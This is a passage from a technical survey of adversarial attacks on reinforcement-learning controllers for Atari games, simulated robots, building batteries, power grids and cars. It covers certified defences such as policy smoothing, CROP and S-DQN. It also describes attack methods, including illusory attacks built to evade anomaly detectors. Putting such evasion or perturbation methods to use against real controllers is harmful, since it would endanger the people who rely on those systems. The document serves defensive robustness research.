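Some older figures may also need correcting. Andam and colleagues found that the original code for the state-adversarial penalty implemented Langevin dynamics incorrectly, and that later projects had copied the error. The original maximal action difference attack could use the same Langevin search, so some published attacks may have been weaker than intended.

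### Changes outside the budget

All these defences train a policy for a particular perturbation budget, and their protection can end abruptly beyond it. In the RADIAL paper's tests, a Pong network trained with the state-adversarial penalty at 1/255 still scored 21 under PGD at 3/255, but scored −19.75 at 5/255.

Ordinary changes in a scene can exceed such budgets. Brightening a picture by 4% of the full range moves every pixel by about 10/255, yet a person would hardly notice. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared changes of this kind, chosen without regard to the policy, with the best norm-limited attacks. They lowered scores about as effectively and altered the picture less, as measured by perceptual similarity. Policies with ordinary training withstood them better than robustly trained ones. Making a policy less sensitive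 to small, arbitrary changes in each pixel therefore doesn't prepare it for a change in the light or the camera angle, and may make it worse at handling one.

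## Averaging a policy over random noise

Adding random noise to every observation smooths a policy's average behaviour even in parts of the input space that training never reached, where a smoothness penalty can fail. A small shift of a noisy observation is hard to tell apart from the noise, so the average behaviour changes little, whatever the policy's network has learned. Researchers have used this to prove limits on the damage an attacker can do. The proofs do not rely on a search for harmful observations, so masked gradients cannot make a policy look more robust than it is.

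### Why the classifier certificate fails

In policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, the controller draws fresh Gaussian noise at each step and runs the network once, so the defence adds almost no computation in use. The averaging is over episodes, because the certificate concerns how well the policy performs across many draws of the noise. The policy also trains with noise so that it learns to handle it.

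The standard certificate for image classifiers compares the distributions of noisy inputs before and after an attack. Adding noise to an image produces a distribution centred on that image, and an attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the distribution by δ without changing its shape. If the two distributions overlap heavily, a class that the classifier predicts for almost all samples from one must still be its prediction for much of the other.

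An attacker can react to the noise added to a controller's observations. Suppose an episode has two steps, with one reading at each. The policy's first action may reveal whether the first draw of noise was positive or negative. The attacker could then raise the second reading by 1 after a positive draw and lower it by 1 after a negative one. This shifts the two halves of the noise distribution in opposite directions. The proof for classifiers does not apply because it requires a single shift δ for the whole distribution.

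### Reducing every attacker to one

Kumar and colleagues repair the proof with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The original lemma gives the lowest probability that an event with probability p under one distribution can have under another. The worst event contains the outcomes whose likelihood under the second distribution is lowest relative to the first. For two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, these outcomes lie on one side of a straight boundary.

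The adaptive version simplifies the attacker in stages:

1. If the attacker makes random choices, replace it with one that always makes the most damaging of them. The new attacker is at least as harmful.
2. Let the attacker spend any leftover budget at the last step. This cannot improve the worst case for the defender.
3. Work backwards from the end. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so once the earlier steps are fixed, only the length of the remaining perturbation affects the worst case. The attacker may as well spend everything it has left at the current step, on a single reading.

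Applying the same argument to each earlier step, back to the first, leaves an attacker that spends its whole budget on one reading of the first observation. This attacker does not adapt to anything that happens, so the distribution of noisy observations is again a shifted Gaussian.

The reduction concerns the worst case over all possible tasks and policies, where an attacker gains nothing by reacting to the noise, so this attack may not be the best one against a real controller. A pendulum, for example, would usually recover from one bad reading.

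### What policy smoothing guarantees

Suppose the smoothed policy reaches some target, such as a total reward of at least 150, with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under any attacker with a budget of B for the whole episode, it still reaches the target with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With B = σ, the policy succeeds at least Φ(0.28) = 61% of the time. With B = 2σ, the guarantee falls to 24%.

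The guarantee holds even if the attacker is time-adaptive and knows the policy's weights, but the attacker must not know the current noise draw before choosing its perturbation. A controller with a predictable random number generator would therefore lose the guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to every possible target and combine the results to get a lower limit on the average reward. For example, suppose a controller scores 200 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, for an average of 190. Under an attack with B = σ, it still scores 200 in at least 61% of episodes, so its average is at least 161. They also construct a one-step task in which an attacker reaches the formula's limit exactly, so no better formula is possible without assumptions about the task.

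Individual actions may change under attack as long as the total reward stays high enough. This is an advantage over certificates that require every action to stay the same, because many actions in a game like Pong hardly affect the score.

### Four tasks and an inconclusive attack

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- Cartpole, a pole-balancing task of up to 200 steps.
- A single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps and earns 1 for a win.
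- The first 250 steps of Freeway.
- Mountain Car, in which a car must climb out of a valley within 999 steps.

They ran each smoothed policy for 10,000 episodes to obtain certificates with 95% confidence. They also attacked undefended policies with a method that conserves its budget by altering an observation only if the policy would then choose an action with a much lower estimated value.

In Pong and Cartpole, the certified reward of the smoothed policy exceeded the reward that the undefended policy earned under attack. This is strong evidence for the defence, because the certified reward is a proved minimum and a better attack could only lower the undefended policy's reward. Kumar and colleagues do not make the same claim for Freeway or Mountain Car.

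Kumar and colleagues adapted the attack to the smoothed policies by averaging the network's output over 128 draws of noise. The policies kept far more reward than the certificate guaranteed, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. The attack may have been weak because, to save budget, its search stops as soon as the averaged output favours the harmful action. The controller acts on a single draw, and at that point many draws would still lead to the original action. A learned attacker, trained on the reward the victim loses, would be a better test.

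The certificate fails for a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. The proof allows for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins the rest of the task, but each round of Pong is nearly independent of the last, so an attacker has to perturb every round. Perturbations of ℓ2 norm b in each of 25 rounds have a total norm of b√25 = 5b, and the certificate has to cover the case where all of that total is applied in a single round. Raising the noise level σ fivefold would compensate, but the policy could not play with that much noise.

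The number of test episodes also limits the guarantee that can be certified. A policy that won all 10,000 test episodes would have a true win rate of at least 99.97%, with 95% confidence, but its guaranteed win rate would still fall to 50% at B = 3.4σ.

### A certificate for each action

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify individual actions as well as total reward. Their method applies to deep Q-networks. At each step, the controller averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If a₁ is that action and a₂ the runner-up, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

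r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

can change the choice. Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the two actions, rescaled so that the lowest value the network can output becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Raising the noise's standard deviation, σ, does not always give a larger radius, because it increases the factor in front of the radius formula but also brings the averaged values closer together. Freeway policies tolerated a σ of up to 1.0, while the suitable range for Pong was about 0.01 to 0.03.

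Wu and colleagues used the method to compare nine ways of training a policy. RADIAL had the largest certified radii in Freeway, while the state-adversarial penalty trained with convex relaxation did best in Pong. The radii in Pong rose and fell in a regular rhythm as the ball moved back and forth, so the same policy was much easier to mislead at some moments than at others.

One of their certificates for the total reward treats the noise over a whole episode as a single long vector. A budget of ε at each of H steps gives a total budget of ε√H. If that equals σ, the median score under attack is at least the score the unattacked policy exceeds 84% of the time. Their argument treats the attacker's perturbations as a fixed sequence, so it does not by itself cover an attacker that reacts to the noise. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same limit and covers that attacker.

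Another certificate uses the radii to list every action an attacker could cause at each step, then searches the tree of all possible episodes for the lowest score. This gives an absolute minimum, but the game must be deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same result. A policy could do well in such a game by memorising a winning sequence and ignoring its observations, which is why Kumar and colleagues used versions of the Atari games with random variation.

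Wu and colleagues compared their certificates with the rewards that policies kept under PGD. The certified minimum never exceeded the measured reward, and for some policies and budgets the two were equal, which means that no attack within the budget could reduce the reward further. In the other cases, the worst-case reward could be anywhere between the two values. In Pong, the tree search gave a useful minimum only for very small budgets.

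### Making a policy that works with noise

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that policies smoothed after training often played badly even without an attack. With noise added, an ordinary policy's score in Pong fell from 21 to −20.8, and a RADIAL policy's score fell from 21 to −21. In Road Runner, an ordinary policy's score fell from 48,320 to 29,640.

The comparison is rather unfair to the earlier methods because Sun, Gao and Weng used σ = 0.1 in Pong, several times the level that Wu and colleagues had found suitable. Their Freeway results also look odd. Three robustly trained networks each scored 22.2 with noise, and attacks with budgets of up to 0.03 per pixel did not change any of the scores. The noise had probably reduced these policies to repeating a single action, such as walking forward, which would explain why the attacks had no effect.

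S-DQN, a method for deep Q-networks, places a denoiser in front of an existing network. The denoiser is a second neural network that tries to recover the original frame from a noisy one. Its training loss combines the squared difference between the recovered and original frames with the usual Q-learning error. The Q-network stays fixed. Without a denoiser, training with the same amount of noise failed completely, with scores of −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway.

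At test time, S-DQN makes several noisy copies of each observation, denoises them and counts the network's best action for each copy as one vote. The controller takes the action with the most votes. The certified radius has the same form as in CROP, except that q₁ and q₂ are now the vote shares of the two leading actions. Vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, so there is no need to estimate the range of the network's values.

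That range can greatly affect the certified radius. Sun, Gao and Weng give an example in which the two leading actions have average values of 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies. The certified radius under CROP is 0.007 if the network's values can range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they can range only from −3.5 to 3.5. Sun, Gao and Weng warn that a range estimated from recorded play may be too narrow and exaggerate the radius. But CROP clips the network's values to the estimated range before averaging, so the range is correct for the clipped network. As long as the controller runs with the same clipping, a bad estimate should worsen its play but not invalidate its certificate.

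### An attack that includes the noise

Earlier tests of smoothed Q-networks used ordinary PGD, which computes gradients as though the controller received the observation without noise. Sun, Gao and Weng adapted PGD to S-DQN. At each step, their attack adds fresh noise to the current perturbed observation, passes the result through the denoiser, and follows the gradient that makes the policy's usual choice less likely. They adapted the director and actor attack in the same way. Every attack in the table could change each pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels.

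| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Adapted PGD | Ordinary director and actor | Adapted director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Freeway, S-DQN kept 94% of its clean reward under ordinary PGD but only 19% when the attack included the smoothing noise. The policy and attack budget were the same in both tests, so most of the apparent robustness came from using an attack that did not account for the defence. This is the closest parallel in reinforcement learning to the breaking of defensive distillation.

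The adapted attack could probably be made stronger. It uses one draw of noise per step instead of averaging over many, and Sun, Gao and Weng do not report whether more draws would lower the rewards further. In Freeway, the director and actor attack did less damage than PGD even though it can plan ahead, so at least one of its two parts was working poorly. S-DQN also resembles the diffusion purification defences described earlier, which failed under better-designed attacks, so its reward of 18.4 in Pong should be tested against such attacks too.

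Smoothing can improve on earlier defences even under the adapted attacks, but how well it works depends heavily on the network behind the denoiser. The next table gives the clean reward and the lowest average reward under PGD or the director and actor attack, again with a budget of 0.05. The attacks on smoothed policies are the adapted versions, and each average covers only five episodes.

| Policy | Pong, no attack | Pong, worst | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, worst | Road Runner, no attack | Road Runner, worst |
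|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0 | 48,320 | 0 |
| State-adversarial penalty | 21.0 | −21.0 | 30.0 | 18.8 | 46,680 | 100 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 | −21.0 | 32.6 | 21.0 | 39,620 | 620 |
| S-DQN | 20.4 | 18.4 | 34.0 | 6.6 | 47,480 | 0 |
| S-DQN on a RADIAL network | 21.0 | 14.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 39,380 | 11,220 |

S-DQN on an ordinary network beats RADIAL on average across the three games, but only because of Pong, and it does worse than RADIAL in the other two. Combining the two defences beats RADIAL alone in every game. This may be because the noise covers budgets well beyond those the penalty and RADIAL networks were trained for. At a budget of 0.01 per pixel, RADIAL without smoothing did about as well as any of the smoothed policies.

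Choosing σ is a compromise here too. In Freeway, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.15 increased S-DQN's reward under the adapted PGD attack from 6.6 to 20.2 but lowered its clean reward from 34.0 to 26.4.

### Smoothed policies for simulated robots

Policies trained with PPO for simulated robots tolerate noise much better than Q-networks trained on video games. Adding noise to an ordinary Hopper policy after training lowered its reward only from 3321 to 3211. Sun, Gao and Weng therefore left out the denoiser in S-PPO, their method for continuous actions. The controller computes an action for each of several noisy copies of the observation and applies the median, both during and after training.

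For continuous actions, the certificate limits how far the median can move. It can't give a radius within which the action stays exactly the same, because a continuous action can always change slightly. If the attacker's ℓ2 budget equals σ, the attacked median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the actions the policy computes without an attack.

Adapting the attacks to the noise made no significant difference against S-PPO. The adapted attacks were slightly weaker than the ordinary versions in six of eight comparisons. In Walker2d, for instance, the ordinary director and actor attack, which ignores the noise, left a reward of 1077, while the adapted version left 1224. This is probably because these policies act much the same with or without noise, so gradients that ignore the noise still point in a useful direction.

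The table gives the clean reward and the lowest reward under four attacks: maximal action difference, robust Sarsa, the 2021 learned attacker, and the director-and-actor attack. The attacks could change each normalised reading by up to 0.075. Sun, Gao and Weng trained each kind of policy 15 times and report results for the median policy.

| Policy | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst |
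|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4301 | 275 | 3321 | 695 |
| Penalty | 4329 | 718 | 2772 | 1087 |
| Penalty, noise added after training | 4290 | 717 | 2354 | 1059 |
| WocaR | 4110 | 1950 | 3652 | 1111 |
| S-PPO | 4552 | 944 | 3583 | 995 |
| S-PPO with penalty | 4566 | 4026 | 2894 | 1523 |
| S-PPO with WocaR | 4363 | 3867 | 2335 | 1053 |
| S-PPO trained against a learned attacker | 4897 | 2170 | 3770 | 1752 |

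Adding noise to a finished policy did not help. Training with both the smoothing and the penalty raised the worst Walker2d result from 718 to 4026. S-PPO alone was still weaker than the best earlier policy in both tasks.

These figures come from far fewer attackers than Andam and colleagues later used, and at least one attacker clearly failed, because the Walker2d policy in the last row earned more under the learned attacker (5010) than without an attack. Results for Humanoid, a simulated human body, show how much can depend on a single attack. S-PPO earned 6956 without an attacker and at least 4620 under three of the attacks, but the director and actor cut its reward to 265.

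### Small budgets and many samples

The certified budgets are much smaller than those used in the attacks. With 100 votes, σ = 0.1 and the usual allowance for sampling error, even a unanimous vote certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.116. Spread evenly over an 84 × 84 frame, that is about a third of one brightness level per pixel. The attacks above could change every pixel by 0.05, which gives an ℓ2 length of 4.2, or 36 times the certified radius. S-DQN's scores under those attacks are therefore experimental results that the certificate does not guarantee.

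Ordinary changes to a scene also fall outside the certificates. The 4% brightening described earlier has an ℓ2 length of about 3.4, and a slight camera tilt or a delayed sensor reading can change the observation even more. Training methods such as CAMP can raise the guaranteed reward but do not extend the guarantee to changes outside the chosen norm.

More votes give a larger certified radius, but the improvement is slow. Using 10,000 votes instead of 100 would raise the largest possible radius from 0.116 to about 0.225. In Pong, S-DQN took 0.009 seconds per step with 5 votes and 0.115 seconds with 100. An Atari player that acts 15 times a second has 0.067 seconds for each decision, so 100 votes would be too slow on the hardware that Sun, Gao and Weng used.

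Five votes were enough for good play, but the certificate applies to the result of an unlimited number of votes. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, a vote of five picks the wrong action 32% of the time. A controller that uses five votes can therefore take an action the certificate seems to rule out.

Sampling also raises doubts about some of the reward certificates in *Breaking the Barrier*. In Road Runner, the largest per-step ℓ2 budget is 0.005. Over 2,500 steps, this gives B = 0.25, which is 5σ. The formula then needs the score that the unattacked policy would fall below only about twice in ten million episodes, but Sun, Gao and Weng estimated it from 1,000 episodes. Their certified minimum for S-DQN, 18,001, appears to be essentially the lowest score in that sample, and the true minimum could be much lower. With 95% confidence, the lowest of 1,000 scores is a valid lower bound only for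 a score that the policy falls below in at least 0.3% of episodes. Their figure of 32,215 at a budget of 0.001 doesn't have this problem, because B then equals σ.

For a physical machine, running enough test episodes may be the main obstacle. Kumar and colleagues needed about half a second to simulate a round of Pong, so 10,000 rounds took little more than an hour. Few people could run a real robot 10,000 times, and a certificate from a simulator applies to the robot only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

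### Attacks that imitate normal observations

Since no certificate covers large perturbations, a designer might rely on smoothing against small ones and on an alarm against large ones. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker could avoid the alarm. Existing attacks produce sequences of observations that make no physical sense, such as a pole that jumps from one side to the other. An illusory attack keeps the false observations consistent with one another.

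A one-step example shows how this is possible. A system starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise, and the controller must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker always disguises state 1 as state 2, and disguises state 2 as state 1 half the time. The controller still sees state 1 a third of the time, as it would without the attack, but it chooses the wrong action in two-thirds of all episodes. Always swapping the two states would be easy to notice, because state 1 would appear two-thirds of the time.

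In general, the attacker minimises the victim's reward subject to a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions. If the divergence is zero, no test can detect the attack, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call it a perfect illusory attack. For the control tasks, they built one by showing the victim a mirror image of the true starting state, then simulating how the system would respond from there to the victim's actions. Because the victim sees only the simulation, its actions do not correct the real system, which drifts.

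They also trained attackers that stay within an ordinary perturbation budget. Training penalises the attacker when a false observation differs from what physics would predict from the previous false observation and the victim's action. The table gives the victim's reward, with the detection rate in brackets. The learned attack and the trained illusory attack could change the observation by up to 0.2 in ℓ2 norm at each step, while the perfect attack had a budget of 1. The detector raised a false alarm in about 3% of episodes without an attack.

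| Task | No attack | Learned attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 5.9 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Staying hidden made the attacks somewhat less effective, especially in HalfCheetah and Hopper, but made almost no difference in CartPole. Ten people who watched recordings did no better than the detector. They judged 34% of normal sequences suspicious, compared with 32% of those with an illusory attack and 81% of those with the learned attack.

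Franzmeyer and colleagues tested policy smoothing only against two ordinary attacks. They scored each attack from 0% (no effect) to 100% (the most damage any attack achieved). At a budget of 0.2, smoothing reduced the learned attack's score from 87% to 72%, but the budget-saving attack designed by Kumar and colleagues stayed at 97%.

No one has yet tried an illusory attack on a smoothed policy. Within the certified budget, the attack could do no more harm than the certified bound, because the proof holds for every attacker, detectable or not. Beyond that budget, the guarantee would no longer apply and a detector would not catch the attack.

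## Attacks on controllers of batteries and robots

In the video games described so far, the score is a fair measure of the damage an attacker does. Harm is harder to measure in physical control. An attacker can change almost every action of a battery controller with little effect on electricity use, or make a vehicle speed without lowering its reward. Tests on such controllers need to measure harm directly, and some of these tests change the conclusion about whether a defence works.

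### Many changed actions, little harm

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) attacks controllers in CityLearn, a simulator of buildings that uses recorded weather and electricity data. Each hour of a simulated year, the controller decides how much to charge or discharge one building's battery. It reads 31 numbers, including the time, the weather forecast, the price of electricity and the battery's charge.

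The main controller, trained with PPO, chooses among 20 levels of charging and discharging. Each figure below is the building's result divided by its result without a controller, so 1 means the controller makes no difference and lower is better. Ramping measures how sharply demand changes from hour to hour.

| Attack | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
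| Untargeted, limited budget | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, smallest possible change | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Targeted | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the controller's actions, but the building still used less electricity than it would have without a controller. The same rate would be a near-total failure for an image classifier. An untargeted attack succeeds if the controller picks any other action, and often the new action only charges the battery slightly faster or slower.

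For the targeted attack, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a second policy to waste as much electricity as possible and used its actions as targets. This resembles the director and actor attack, except that the second policy was trained as if it could dictate every action, and the search for perturbations had no fixed budget. Consumption more than tripled, but the perturbations were about ten times larger than in the untargeted attacks and shifted temperature readings by several degrees every hour. The figure of 3.27 therefore shows how much harm the controller can do when badly misled, but is little guide to what small perturbations can achieve.

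### Aiming to reverse the action

The most harmful error for a battery is usually to discharge when it should charge, or the reverse. Broda-Milian and colleagues targeted this error by adding a layer to the attacker's copy of the network. For the discrete controller, the layer returns only the highest logit among the charging actions and the highest among the discharging actions. The attacker tries to raise the lower of these two logits above the other, so any action in the opposite direction counts as a success.

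A continuous battery controller outputs a single number y, which is positive for charging and negative for discharging. Most published attacks need at least two outputs to compare, so the layer turns y into the pair (y, −y). If y is 0.4, the pair is (0.4, −0.4) and the margin between its entries is 2y = 0.8. Reducing the margin pushes y through zero towards full discharge. A direct attack instead maximises the distance from the original action, such as (y − 0.4)², which also grows if the battery merely charges faster.

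The next table compares the two kinds of attack, both using PGD with a budget of 0.05. Most readings run from 0 to 1, so the budget is 5% of their range. The continuous controller was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

| Controller and attack | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping | Hours with the direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
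| Continuous, reversal | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| Discrete, direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| Discrete, reversal | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

With the same budget, the attack aimed at reversal raised the continuous controller's electricity use to 24% above the level with no controller, compared with 2% above it under the direct attack. The direct attack may have been weaker than necessary, because the published algorithm starts its search at the true observation, where the distance it maximises has no gradient, as with the smoothness penalties. The search evidently moved away from that point, but a random start would have made the comparison fairer.

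Consumption is a better basis for comparing the two controllers than the reversal rate, which also exaggerates the difference between them. A switch from a very slight charge to a very slight discharge counts as a reversal, and a controller limited to 20 levels has fewer such slight actions available.

### Discrete actions as a defence

The discrete controller used much less electricity under attack, but it had also been trained with a different algorithm. To separate the effect of discrete actions from that of the algorithm, Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a continuous controller with PPO. They then ran a milder reversal attack, which had a budget of at most 0.03 and left some readings unchanged. The table gives the increase in each measure.

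| Controller | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, continuous | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, continuous | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

With the same algorithm, discrete actions reduced the increase in consumption by three quarters but made little difference to ramping. The continuous PPO controller needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to reach similar performance, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of action type.

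Discretising the actions could in principle mask gradients, because the chosen level changes only in jumps, but an attack can avoid this by working on the logits. In *The ART of CityLearn*, a thesis on the same experiments, Broda-Milian (2024) recommends a loss based on differences between logits, which also avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy. The untargeted attacks changed 99% of the actions, which would be very unlikely if the gradients were useless.

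Broda-Milian and colleagues also used a transfer attack. They trained a substitute network to imitate each controller from records of its observations and actions, then took a single gradient step on it. If the discrete controller were masking its gradients, this attack might do more damage than a direct one. At a budget of 0.05, the transfer attack raised consumption by 0.03, while the white-box reversal attack raised it by 0.08. The discrete controller lost all its benefit only at a budget of about 0.13, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the continuous controllers. Since these perturbations did not depend on the victims' own gradients, the discrete controller's advantage seems real.

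However, discretising does not remove the harmful actions. The targeted attack that more than tripled consumption was against the discrete controller, which can still charge or discharge at full power. Causing those actions apparently takes a larger perturbation, though the experiments don't show why. A stronger test would use an attacker that plans over many hours within a small budget.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested a simulated power grid controller that sets batteries, transformers and other devices to discrete levels. PGD increased the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437. They did not test a continuous controller for comparison, so discrete actions may have helped, but they did not prevent serious harm.

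In CityLearn, Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a discrete controller against a learned attacker. Every attack they tried increased this controller's consumption by less than the ordinary one's, but it used so much more electricity without an attack that the ordinary controller still did better under untargeted attacks. One likely reason for the higher consumption is that the attacker in training could shift most readings by between 16% and 52% of their range. Even with such large shifts, that attacker raised consumption only about as much as the one-step transfer attack did at 0.07, so it was probably far from the strongest possible attacker. None of the controllers used distillation or a smoothness penalty, so how well either would protect a battery controller remains unknown.

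### When the reward hides the harm

Reward is an unreliable measure of harm when it combines safety with other goals. In the voltage experiment, Chung and Zhang gave the controller a reward that also covers power losses and wear on the equipment:

| Attack | Reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 650 |
| FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |

FGSM reduced reward more than PGD, but PGD caused nearly twice as many violations. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between performance and safety in a simulated four-legged robot, in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their learned attacker reduced the robot's speed by only 13% but tripled its rate of falls. Random noise with the same budget had little effect on speed or falls.

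Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn reward while limiting a separate safety cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* measures both reward and safety cost under attack. In a driving simulator, attacks left the reward between 247 and 256, compared with 256.5 without an attack, but raised the average number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to as many as 11.93. In DroneRun, a simulated task in which a drone must stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, a larger attack budget raised both the reward and the safety cost, presumably because flying too fast earns more reward.

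The total safety cost per episode can also be misleading. In DroneCircle, where a drone must not cross a boundary, attacks with the largest budget ended 94% of episodes early. This lowered the total cost even though the drone broke the rule more often per step.

### Smoothness penalties for safe robots

The attacker in the safe-RL study has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task. It uses these to train a model that scores how far a situation differs from safe behaviour, another that predicts how the robot moves, and a substitute policy. While the robot is running, the attacker reads and alters its observations, but chooses the changes using only the attacker's own models. Recordings of another controller for the same task usually worked about as well as recordings of the victim.

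The study tested six hardened controllers from *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022). Three used the state-adversarial smoothness penalty described earlier. They differed in the attack used to alter observations during training, which maximised either the change in output, the safety cost or the reward. The other three trained on altered observations without the penalty.

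The table gives the average safety cost per episode of up to 300 steps, at a budget of 0.10. Each step on which the robot breaks a safety rule adds 1 to the cost. CarCircle is a driving task in which the car must not cross a boundary.

| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained on reward-seeking attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
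| Trained on cost-seeking attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty, largest change in output | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, cost-seeking attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, reward-seeking attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | (excluded) |

The last DroneRun entry is missing because that controller earned almost no reward even without an attack.

In CarCircle, random noise of the same size led to a cost of 48 for the undefended controller, but only 0.1 to 15 for the three trained without the penalty. Under attack, those three had costs of 65 to 72. Testing with noise alone would have made all three look well protected.

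The penalty worked much better, especially when training applied it to the observations most likely to cause a safety violation. Penalising the largest change in output reduced the CarCircle cost by 42%, while penalising the change under the cost-seeking attack reduced it by 99%. This fits the CityLearn results, where the direction of a change in action mattered more than whether the action changed. However, each task had only one controller of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

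The study also attacked the best CarCircle controller using the controller's own gradients. This raised its cost from 0.8 to 7.5, so the black-box attack had missed most of the possible harm. But a similar white-box attack on the undefended controller produced a cost of about 101, so the defence still prevented more than 90% of the damage. Neither attack was designed around the smoothness penalty, and a learned attacker might do more damage.

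The DroneRun results are much less reliable. On the undefended controller, the black-box attack caused a cost of 65.6, while random noise caused 128.8 in another of the study's experiments and a white-box attack caused 267.1. An attack that does less damage than random noise is a poor test of any defence, so the best controller's cost of 0.0 is weak evidence of robustness. The high costs of the controllers trained without the penalty may only mean that the attack happened to work better on them.

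In the study, the penalty also reduced the clean reward in DroneRun to 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended controller. The lower reward may mean that the drone was flying more slowly and keeping further below the speed limit, which would lower the safety cost under attack even if its policy were no smoother. In CarRun, a similar task for a car, undefended controllers trained with a different safe-RL algorithm drove more slowly than the usual controller. They had no safety cost at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker used their gradients. A fair test of the penalty would include an undefended controller trained to be equally cautious.

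The study also ran the attack on a small robot car on an indoor track. The car left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of 5 runs with random noise. The car's controller had no defence, and the attacker altered data inside the robot's software rather than the scene in front of the camera.

### Smoothing constraints for a simulated car

Two related studies add a smoothing constraint to a controller that sets a simulated car's acceleration during left turns across traffic. The first, *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), limits the average squared difference between the car's actions with and without an attack. It also trains the controller against a learned attacker and limits the estimated collision risk.

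The attacker works like the director and actor, but it earns reward only for making the car crash, not for lowering the driver's reward, which also depends on speed. The table gives the percentage of successful turns for an undefended SAC controller, an earlier robust method called DARRL, and the new controller.

| Budget | Undefended | DARRL | With smoothing constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
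| 0.01 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.03 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 74.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 68.2 | 87.2 |

Both robust controllers did better at a budget of 0.05 than at 0.03. This is one of the warning signs listed earlier, and it suggests that the attack at 0.05 was failing, unless Fan and colleagues trained separate controllers for each budget. They also do not say whether they retrained the attacker against each controller. If they did not, the comparison could favour the controller the attacker had trained against.

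Fan and colleagues also tested an undefended controller trained with TD3, another standard algorithm. It was the least sensitive of the undefended controllers to small changes around five sampled observations, yet it completed only 5% of its turns at a budget of 0.05. They conclude that "local smoothness does not guarantee overall robustness". Five observations are a small sample, but the conclusion is plausible, because slight changes in acceleration can add up until the car reaches the junction at the wrong moment.

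*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that can act on at most 5 of the 30 steps in an episode. The attacker learned which steps to attack, and the smoothing constraint applied only to those steps. At an attack budget of 0.05, the study's controller completed 95.6% of its turns, compared with 42.2% for DARRL and 12.8% for an undefended SAC controller. At 0.07, its success rate fell to 61.3%. When the attacker could act on every step, the controller succeeded about as often as the best alternative but had 27% fewer collisions.

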